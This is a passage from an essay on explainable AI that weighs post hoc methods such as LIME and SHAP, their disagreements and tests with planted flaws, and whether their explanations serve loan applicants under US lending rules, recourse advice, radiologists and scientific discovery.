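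The engineer also has to decide what "removing" an entry means, because the software won't accept an application with income left blank. She could replace each entry with the average instead of zero. Suppose the average applicant earns 35,000 and has saved 12,000. If the engineer replaces both entries, the software still approves the application because 12,000 is above the limit for savings. An explanation that treats income and savings as irrelevant now passes the test too. This makes some sense if the question is why this applicant did better than average, since the software would also have approved an average applicant, but replacing the entries with zero answers a different question.

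SHAP avoids naming only one of the two inputs, but it can give the same explanation for banks with different rules. Suppose approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and the replacement value is zero. At the first bank, whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of ½. At a second bank that requires both a high income and high savings, whichever input comes first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each again gets ½. Yet if the applicant spent her savings, the first bank would still approve her and the second would not.

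### When explanation methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give conflicting results for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of these disagreements in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, of whom 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. The data scientists considered two methods to disagree if they picked different top inputs, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs.

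Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measurements. For example, the *feature agreement* between explanations A and B is

|top_k(A) ∩ top_k(B)| / k,

the share of inputs that the two lists of the k most important have in common. If two top-five lists share three inputs, their agreement is 0.6. The researchers then applied six explanation methods to models trained on criminal records, loan applications, news articles and photographs.

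- For a neural network trained on the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for at least some defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.
- For news articles, most pairs agreed on the exact rank of fewer than 10% of the top words.
- For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well when they used the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, ranked single pixels with a correlation of 0.001.

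In a separate study, 25 academics and practitioners looked at pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on if the two conflicted. When SHAP was one of the two, they chose it two thirds of the time. The most common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%), and that its explanation matched their intuitions (32%). Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb for resolving them, five had no method, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity.

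Disagreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is wrong. For example, an original system might compute 3a + b, with a = 1 and b = 10. The Gradient method measures how steeply the output rises with each input, which gives 3 for a and 1 for b. Gradient × Input multiplies each slope by the input's value, which gives 3 for a and 10 for b. The two methods rank the inputs in opposite orders, but both are right, because a small change in a has a larger effect than an equal change in b, while b contributes more to the total.

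Much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found follows this pattern. Gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over nearby points. Gradient × Input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, which also divides up the total. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. Other conflicts are harder to excuse, such as one interviewee's example of an explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards a loan refusal and another in which it counted against the refusal.

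Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are correct either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that explanation methods agree more about it, with a setting that controls how much. This may be useful to someone still choosing a model, but it doesn't help the bank explain the software that refused Steve, because a retrained model is a different system.

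### Several models of one black box

Sullivan suggests that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations might work better together than any does alone. This would be idealization of Weisberg's third kind, like chemists' use of both valence bond and molecular orbital theory. For example, SHAP could show how much each entry contributed to Steve's score, and a counterfactual explanation could show what would have reversed the decision.

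Using several methods also makes deception harder. Slack and colleagues found that attacks designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME.

Sullivan admits that nobody has a rule for combining the explanations when they conflict. An average of Gradient and Gradient × Input wouldn't answer the question that either one addresses, because they measure different quantities. A majority vote would count Gradient and SmoothGrad as two independent votes, though they usually agree because they measure nearly the same thing. Scientists trust a result more if several methods support it, but only if the methods are unlikely to share the same mistake.

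She also worries that several explanations at once would confuse ordinary users, and thinks the approach may suit only engineers who audit models.

Fleisher claims only that ideas from epistemology and the philosophy of science can "partially alleviate" the disagreement problem, which seems right. If two explanations are idealized models with different purposes, a conflict between them may disappear once someone states what each is a model of. For example, the numbers 3 and 10 no longer conflict once we label them "slope" and "contribution". But if two methods make opposite claims about the same thing, such as whether removing the bankruptcy from an application would help, labels won't reconcile them, and someone has to run the original system on the application without the bankruptcy.

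### Planting the truth

Another way to test explanation methods is to build a black box with a known flaw and see whether the methods reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the training X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty. A network could then recognize that group from the tag without using the bones.

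They also checked that the network had learned to associate the tag with "pre-puberty". They added the tag to X-rays that the network had placed in other groups and counted how often its answer switched to "pre-puberty". If it switched more than 85% of the time, the network counted as flawed. Networks counted as normal if no planted signal caused this switch more than 10% of the time.

The researchers tested four heatmap methods by comparing their maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For flawed networks on tagged hand X-rays, the similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match, so someone looking for the tag could find it in the maps. But normal networks, which ignored the tag, also produced maps that highlighted it, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. For the dogs, the two kinds of network were almost indistinguishable. With the Gradient method, the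 normal network's maps matched the tag slightly better (0.76) than the flawed network's did (0.71).

A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the network relies on it. The check that Adebayo and colleagues used to classify their networks is much better evidence, and anyone who suspects the tag can repeat it. Suspecting the tag in the first place is harder. All the methods did badly with a blurred background, which most people wouldn't notice.

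Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some got a warning about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, with warning |
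|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for. That is a little harsh, since the heatmaps and concept scores did lower the median rating from 4 to 3 for the flawed model and not for the normal one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital that got this rating for a diagnostic system might well use it. The influential training images made people equally doubtful about both models, so they didn't help people tell the two apart.

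The experiment shows why the huskies and wolves were an easy case. Snow is visible and familiar, and nearly half of the students had thought of it before they saw any explanation. However, Adebayo and colleagues studied only images and didn't test LIME or SHAP, so the exact numbers may not apply to a bank's software.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some methods may be able to reveal unknown signals. Its scores compare explanations of models with and without a planted signal. In the original experiment, three of the four methods also produced only weakly similar maps (0.35 to 0.39) for flawed and normal networks, even on hand X-rays without the tag. The maps may therefore contain a clue that a computer could find by comparing two networks, but an engineer who has only the flawed network cannot make that comparison.

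Planted truths can also lead researchers to misjudge an explanation. Suppose one sensor measures a sign of disease plus room temperature, and another measures only room temperature. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading contains no information about the disease, so a researcher who planted the truth in the data might mark it as irrelevant and penalize any explanation that names it. But the model depends on it heavily. Clark, Zhumagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, argue that popular methods can't reliably answer important questions about a model, its training data or a particular input. An explanation can be right about one of these and wrong about another, so a fair test has to specify which one the explanation is supposed to describe.

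### Predictions that could fail

Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, propose that scientists treat the output of an explanation method as a source of hypotheses, and accept a hypothesis only after testing it on new evidence. Following the philosopher Heather Douglas, they think an explanation needn't be a prediction but must lead to testable predictions, since otherwise it could be a just-so story. On their account, a good test compares hypotheses that all fit what we already know, but only one of which leads us to expect the new result.

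They borrow a measure of this from Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger. The power of a hypothesis H to explain a result E is

[P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)],

where P(H | E) is the probability of H once E has happened. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that H has no bearing on E.

The bank that accepts a high income or high savings shows how this works. Four hypotheses fit the approval of an applicant who had both, and they make different predictions about two new applications:

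| Hypothesis | High income, low savings | Low income, high savings |
|---|---|---|
| Only income matters | approve | refuse |
| Only savings matter | refuse | approve |
| Either is enough | approve | approve |
| Both are necessary | refuse | refuse |

Two queries are enough to tell all four apart. Elimination couldn't do this because it tested "only income matters" on the first application and "only savings matter" on the second. Both explanations passed, but they would have failed if the tests had been swapped.

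Suppose an engineer thinks "only income matters" and "only savings matter" are equally likely, ignores the other two hypotheses, and allows a 5% chance that an unknown exception will make a prediction wrong. If the software refuses the application with a low income and high savings, the probability of the income hypothesis rises from 50% to 95%. If it approves the application, the probability falls to 5%. The explanatory power is (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9. Running the original application again would have a power of 0, since both hypotheses predict approval.

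The example also shows the danger of considering too few rivals. The software approves this application, so the engineer would become 95% confident in the false conclusion that only savings matter. She would discover her mistake if she ran the other query.

Schirris (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, similarly treats explanations as conjectures, and adds that a good one should be hard to vary. LIME's explanations often fail this requirement. If an engineer can get a different list of reasons by changing the width of the neighbourhood, and has no independent reason to prefer one width, she shouldn't rely much on either list.

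### Tumours and caffeine

Boge and Mosig focus mainly on what scientists can learn about the world, and their cases show that tests can vary greatly in quality. In one, Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognize images of tissue that contained a tumour. Activation maps highlighted certain regions, and the natural hypothesis was that these were cancerous, but the network might have been responding to bright pixels. Schuster and Boge (2025) hold that a trustworthy explanation has to reflect what the prediction was based on. Looking at the same image again couldn't show what that was, so Schuhmacher and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which chemical stains marked the tumour, and found that the highlighted regions matched the stained ones.

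In another case, a network identified tumours with a particular defect in DNA repair, and its heatmaps highlighted regions rich in mucus. Doctors already knew that such regions were connected with the defect, and Boge and Mosig point out that the interpretation of the heatmaps depended almost entirely on this knowledge. The maps made sense to experts, but nobody tested the explanation by deriving a new prediction from them. Many of the participants who had to choose between conflicting explanations of COMPAS made a similar mistake when they picked the one that fitted their intuitions.

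Boge and Mosig's best case comes from pharmacology. Feldmann and colleagues trained models to predict which compounds act on two biological targets instead of one, and used Shapley values (the quantities behind SHAP) to find the atoms that mattered. In some compounds, these atoms formed a caffeine structure. The models also misclassified almost all of the few single-target compounds that contained caffeine, which is good evidence that they relied on the caffeine structure. Feldmann and colleagues then searched the literature and found a separate class of caffeine compounds that act on two targets.

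Boge and Mosig think the only reasonable explanation left was that caffeine really is connected with the double effect. The evidence seems weaker than that, because people who search for caffeine compounds with two targets will tend to find confirming examples, and the search didn't include similar compounds without caffeine. Some compounds with caffeine have only one target, so caffeine can't be enough by itself. Boge and Mosig describe a better test, which would compare a large, varied group of compounds with caffeine to a group without it.

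Such a test is always necessary because, as Oh and Jin pointed out, a model can be accurate without working the way the world does. They conclude that an explanation can suggest how the world might work, but evidence for how it actually works has to come from another source, such as an independent theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Even the suggestion is of little use until someone connects it with what chemists already know, because the inputs that most help a model predict may do so only through coincidences in its training data.

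## Does the answer depend on what the explanation is for?

A chemist who wants ideas for experiments can risk a wrong explanation, because the experiments will reveal the mistake. Steve will probably never find out if his explanation is wrong, so the same explanation model could be good enough for the chemist but not for him.

### Telling someone why the bank refused

Fleisher thinks that anyone who deprives a person of a loan, a job or freedom owes that person a *normative explanation*, meaning the moral reasons for the treatment. The reasons have to be true, and the person has to be in a position to understand them. If the bank tells Steve that it refused him because his low income made him likely to default, his income must have caused the decision. If something else caused it, the bank hasn't given him the explanation it owes him, even if a low income would have been a good reason to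 refuse.

American lending law includes a similar accuracy condition. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the official interpretation of the rules. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for a refusal, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The comment gives the age of a car as an example. But the lender need not describe how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The lender therefore has to be right about what the decision depended on, but doesn't have to know how the software reached it. (Such a short notice barely meets Fleisher's second condition, since Steve has to guess whether he has lived at his address for too short a time or too long.)

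The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) applied these rules to black boxes. It told lenders not to use an algorithm so complex that they can't give specific and accurate reasons. It added in a note that lenders who rely on post hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but this did not repeal the duty to give reasons, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

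If LIME named the right main factor 95% of the time and a bank refused 100,000 people a year, 5,000 of them would get a false reason. The bank could catch many of these mistakes by testing each reason on its software before sending the refusal letter.

### Could a justification replace the explanation?

Babic and colleagues think people like Steve should ask for a justification instead. They illustrate their distinction between motivating and normative reasons with John, who suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it. His wish for a test is his motivating reason, since it explains why he donated. But he doesn't have a good normative reason, because his doctor could test him without putting other patients at risk.

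Babic and colleagues point out that courts often care more about normative reasons. An American appeal judge reviews the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion and usually doesn't ask what really motivated her. The decision can stand even if her past as a prosecutor influenced it, provided that the stated reasons are sound. Babic and colleagues want people to treat algorithms similarly. If software puts a patient low in the queue for a kidney, the hospital should justify his place by his need, the chance that a transplant would succeed and how long he could expect to live, and it should respect moral limits such as a ban on using race. Suppose the queue contains 50 young, healthy black patients and 50 older white patients in poor health, and the software puts every white patient first. People can tell without looking inside the black box that this result is hard to justify.

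A true explanation doesn't make a decision fair. An algorithm that openly marks down patients who drive red sports cars would be easy to understand but still unacceptable. But a justification often depends on an explanation. The hospital can't defend Tom's place by saying that race played no part unless someone has checked whether the software's answer depends on race. The comparison with appeals is also imperfect, because software doesn't write an opinion as a trial judge does. Someone at the hospital would have to write one afterwards, perhaps without knowing what decided the case.

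Hatherley and colleagues point out that people can't reliably act on an insincere justification, even a good one. If the bank told Steve it had refused him because of his debts, when the software's decision was based on his income, he could pay off the debts and be refused again.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that it is a mistake to look for the software's motivating reasons at all. Philosophers have two main views of what it means to explain an action by someone's reasons:

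- On the first, her reasons are states that cause her to act or dispose her to. But motivating reasons also involve a normative attitude, such as taking something to count in favour of the action, and Graff finds it unclear how any state of a black box could ground one.
- On the second, the explanation shows how the decision looked good from her own perspective. This only works if she has concerns and beliefs that we can recognize, and black boxes don't.

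Graff concludes that the output of explanation methods is better described as a causal explanation, and that calling it a reason could lead people to rely on it too much. Graff is replying to two defences of the opposite view, Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* and *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022). Baum and colleagues want explanations to give reasons so that a person who acts on a system's output can properly be held responsible. On Graff's view, a loan officer could still be responsible, because she has her own reasons and can consider a causal explanation of the software's output among other things.

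If Graff is right, LIME isn't specially at fault for not reporting the software's motivating reasons, because the software has none. Rudin's short rule lists have none either. Babic and colleagues come close to conceding this when they write that machines generally lack "readily discernible motivations". Steve can still ask which of his circumstances made the difference and get an answer from a causal explanation.

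Whether the bank owes him an explanation is a separate question. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to one is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. But if the bank does give a reason, it should be the actual reason for its decision.

### Advice on getting a different decision

*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes Mario, a homeowner whose bank refuses him a loan for a renovation. He might ask what led to the refusal or how to improve his chances next time. Computer scientists call the second problem *algorithmic recourse*.

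The two questions can have different answers. Suppose the software refused Mario mainly because he went bankrupt four years ago. He can't undo the bankruptcy, so good advice might leave it out and suggest that he find a guarantor. But a letter giving the reasons for the refusal would break the American rule if it left the bankruptcy out.

A correct list of reasons can also be useless as advice. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, call this problem "reasons without recourse". In one of their examples, a model denies a person credit, and she can't reverse the decision by changing any of the four features with the largest SHAP scores. She can't change some of them, such as her age, and changing the others, such as how much of her available credit she uses, wouldn't help. Changes to two features that weren't on the list, her monthly income and whether she has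 multiple credit lines, could reverse the decision.

Cheon and colleagues propose to list features by their *responsiveness score* instead. For an input j, this is

μ_j(x) = Pr[f(x′) = approve],

where x′ is drawn from all the applications that the person could reach by changing input j. They work through the case of a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor:

| Change | Software's decision | Score |
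|---|---|---|
| Two loans, one loan or none | approve, refuse, approve | 2/3 |
| A guarantor | approve | 1 |
| A different age | not possible | 0 |

The refusal at one loan shows why vague advice is risky. If the bank only told her to reduce her loans, she might pay off two of them and be refused again.

The bank can calculate these scores by running the original software, so it doesn't need an explanation model. If every score is zero, either she has to change several things at once or nothing she can do will help. Cheon and colleagues give an example of the second case, where the most accurate model refuses everyone aged 60 or over, whatever their savings. They suggest a lender could withhold the explanation in such cases and notify developers or regulators. That makes sense if the explanation is meant as advice, but an American lender would still owe the applicant the true reasons.

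To know which changes are possible, the bank needs facts that aren't in the software. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) warns that methods without these facts can recommend that people "lower their age". *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adds that the advice must be feasible for the particular person. A 10% rise in income may be realistic for one applicant but not for another who looks after a sick parent.

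The bank also needs to know what else will change. Suppose its software gives one point for each 1,000 of income and two points for each year in the current job, and approves anyone with 60 points. Mario earns 40,000 and has been in his job for eight years, so he has 56 points. He would have been approved with an income of 44,000, but if he takes a new job at 46,000, his years in the job go back to zero and his score falls to 46.

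Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, therefore separate contrastive explanations, such as "you would have been approved with 4,000 more", from recommendations about what to do. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, compare three methods, each of which looks for the cheapest option that meets a condition:

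- Counterfactual explanations look for an altered application x′ with L̂(x′) = 1.
- Causal recourse looks for an action a with P(L̂(Xᵖ) = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.
- Improvement-focused recourse looks for an action a with P(Lᵖ = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ t.

Here L̂ is the software's decision, L is whether the applicant is really qualified, p marks the situation after she has acted, and t is the chance of success she wants. The first method requires only the software and an estimate of how hard each change would be. The second also requires knowing how one change leads to others, as Mario's new job does. The third requires knowing what makes someone qualified.

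The difference between the last two matters when many people follow the same advice. König and colleagues imagine a company that uses software to choose whom to interview for programming jobs. The software has learned that good candidates often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A degree teaches people to program, but GitHub activity is only a sign of skill, and people can fake it with tools that post something every day.

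Suppose that 80 of every 100 very active applicants are good programmers, and that the company interviews any group in which at least half are good programmers. It advises rejected applicants to be more active, and 150 of them install such a tool, though only 15 of the 150 are good programmers. Now 95 of the 250 active applicants, or 38%, are good programmers. When the company retrains its software, the software will stop rewarding activity and will again reject people who followed the advice.

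*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) had already warned that advice aimed only at acceptance can lead people to game the software. König and colleagues found that counterfactual explanations and causal recourse often stopped working after the software was retrained, while improvement-focused recourse kept working in a wide range of cases. An explanation model with perfect fidelity to the current software can't solve this problem, because the applicant will be assessed by a later version.

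### Helping doctors decide

A radiologist who uses software to read X-rays has to decide whether to accept its answer. In a 2026 defence of post hoc explanations in the *Hastings Center Report*, Hatherley and colleagues give several reasons to think that an explanation can help her decide.

Hatherley and colleagues' best evidence comes from Senoner and colleagues, who asked radiologists to find lung lesions on chest X-rays with the help of a black-box system. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also got saliency maps. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations sometimes reduced overreliance on AI.

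Critics can cite studies that found the opposite. Vered and colleagues found that explanations didn't reduce *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer instead of checking it, and sometimes increased it. Jesus and colleagues found that people sometimes performed worse with explanations than without them. Kenny and colleagues found that explanations didn't increase trust.

The last finding is the least worrying, since more trust in unreliable software would be bad for patients. The effect on patients depends on which answers the doctor accepts. Suppose the software gives the right yes-or-no diagnosis for 900 of 1,000 patients. A doctor who always follows it gets 900 right. If the explanations lead her to overrule 60 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones, she gets 915 right, but if she overrules 90 of the right ones instead of 45, she gets 870. The studies may therefore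 all be correct about the tasks they examined, and a hospital can't assume that its own case resembles Senoner's.

Better diagnoses also don't prove that the saliency maps were right about the network. A map could help just by making the radiologist look again at part of the lung, whether or not the network used that part. If the hospital only wants more accurate diagnoses, it may not care whether the maps are right. But then it needs a trial that compares doctors with and without the maps, which a high fidelity score can't replace. It should probably also try simpler aids. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* points out that the probability that a prediction is correct is directly useful to people, while feature importance scores can help only indirectly.

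Hatherley and colleagues' second argument, that explanations give doctors a functional understanding of the software, does require the explanation to be right about the network. If the explanation names the wrong features, a doctor may misjudge how much weight to give the output and mislead the patient when she explains her decision.

They also argue that explanations can help doctors justify their decisions. They accept that an explanation alone can't show that the software's answer is correct, since a map might accurately show what the network relied on even when the network made a mistake. But doctors can combine it with what Theunissen and Browning call *institutional explanations*, such as who designed the system, how they tried to avoid bias and how they worked with its users. Hatherley and colleagues would add the system's reliability, its training data and the cases it is known to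 handle badly. This is sensible, but most of the justification seems to come from the track record, which a doctor could consult without any explanation model. Babic and colleagues make a similar point about paracetamol, which doctors trust because of trials and regulators although nobody fully understands how it works.

Finally, Hatherley and colleagues compare the software with human experts, who often can't report how they reached a judgement and whose explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence. They see no reason to hold software to a higher standard. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* rejects the claim that human decisions are just as opaque. A doctor who states her reasons may try to follow them in the next case, and her colleagues can complain if she doesn't, but a saliency map has no such effect on a network's later decisions. In any case, hospitals' tolerance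 of poor explanations from people is a weak reason to add poor explanations from software.

Hospitals can reduce some of the risks, for example by making doctors wait 30 seconds or record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation. Hatherley and colleagues don't think explanations solve the whole problem, and they also want careful training and continued monitoring of systems in use.

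### Learning about the world

Scientists often want to explain a model to learn about the phenomenon it was trained on. Oh distinguishes this *phenomenon understanding* from *model understanding*. For example, "the network relies on this kind of cell" is a claim about the model, while "this kind of cell plays a part in the disease" is a claim about the world.

In his 2024 defence of post hoc methods, Oh argues that scientists can get from one to the other through *mediated understanding*. Like Boge and Mosig, he wants scientists to draw hypotheses from a model's behaviour and test them. What they already know helps them choose a method and decide which patterns to pursue. Oh accepts that the methods are often unreliable. He cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that popular ones, including SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a network behaves, and he recommends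 methods designed for a specific task.

His main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues, who applied explanation methods to networks trained on images of pancreatic tissue. Researchers have traditionally focused on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied on two other types of cell and on nerve structures. The explanations also led the team to look at fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that make hormones. When they measured how far the islets were from fat cells, they found that the two were significantly closer in people with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index. They suggested that signals from the fat cells affect how the islets work.

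The explanations support the claim about what the network relied on, while the measurements support the claim about distance and would do so even if the explanations were wrong about the network. The claim about signals is still a hypothesis, because diabetes might instead cause fat to build up near the islets.

Oh and Jin ask whether better models and better explanations could make the extra evidence unnecessary. They describe a chain, f ← h ← g, in which a model h approximates the phenomenon f, and an explanation g approximates h. They work through three cases and argue that g does not necessarily show how f works, no matter how reliable h is or how faithful g is to h.

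DeGrave and colleagues examined networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches, so the maps had correctly identified a feature the networks used. But the markers had nothing to do with the disease. They differed because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

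Testing at new hospitals wouldn't help if the misleading feature were the same everywhere. Suppose staff always position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that responds to posture would then make the same predictions as one that responds to the disease, for every patient anyone could find. To tell the networks apart, researchers need a sick patient in a healthy patient's posture. They could edit an image or find a ward that positions everybody the same way, but either would require knowing something about the disease or the ward.

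In the third case, the model matches the phenomenon on every possible input. Two networks could both do this even if only one goes through the same steps as the phenomenon, just as the loop and the formula both add up the numbers from 1 to n. Both networks could also have perfectly faithful explanations. A scientist with the first network would end up with a true account of the phenomenon, but only by luck, because with the second she would have had equally good evidence for a false account.

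Scientists could try to avoid this by building known causes into a network's design, so that it has to work as the phenomenon does. Oh and Jin reply that the scientists would then have supplied the structure themselves. The network could also carry out each prescribed step in its own way.

This argument is convincing for claims about mechanisms but weaker for claims about what an outcome depends on. If researchers checked a model against experiments in which they set each input themselves, close agreement would be good evidence about what the real outcome depends on, even if the model's inner steps were wrong. But most models are trained and tested on observational data, and even if researchers ran such experiments, Oh and Jin would count them as evidence from outside the chain.

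They leave room for explanations as a source of hypotheses, which is close to what Oh defended in 2024, but they differ from Oh on what gets credit for a discovery. Klein and colleagues' explanations gave them a good reason to measure the distance between islets and fat cells. But to learn whether fat cells affect islets, someone would have to expose islets to fat cells' signals and compare them with unexposed islets.
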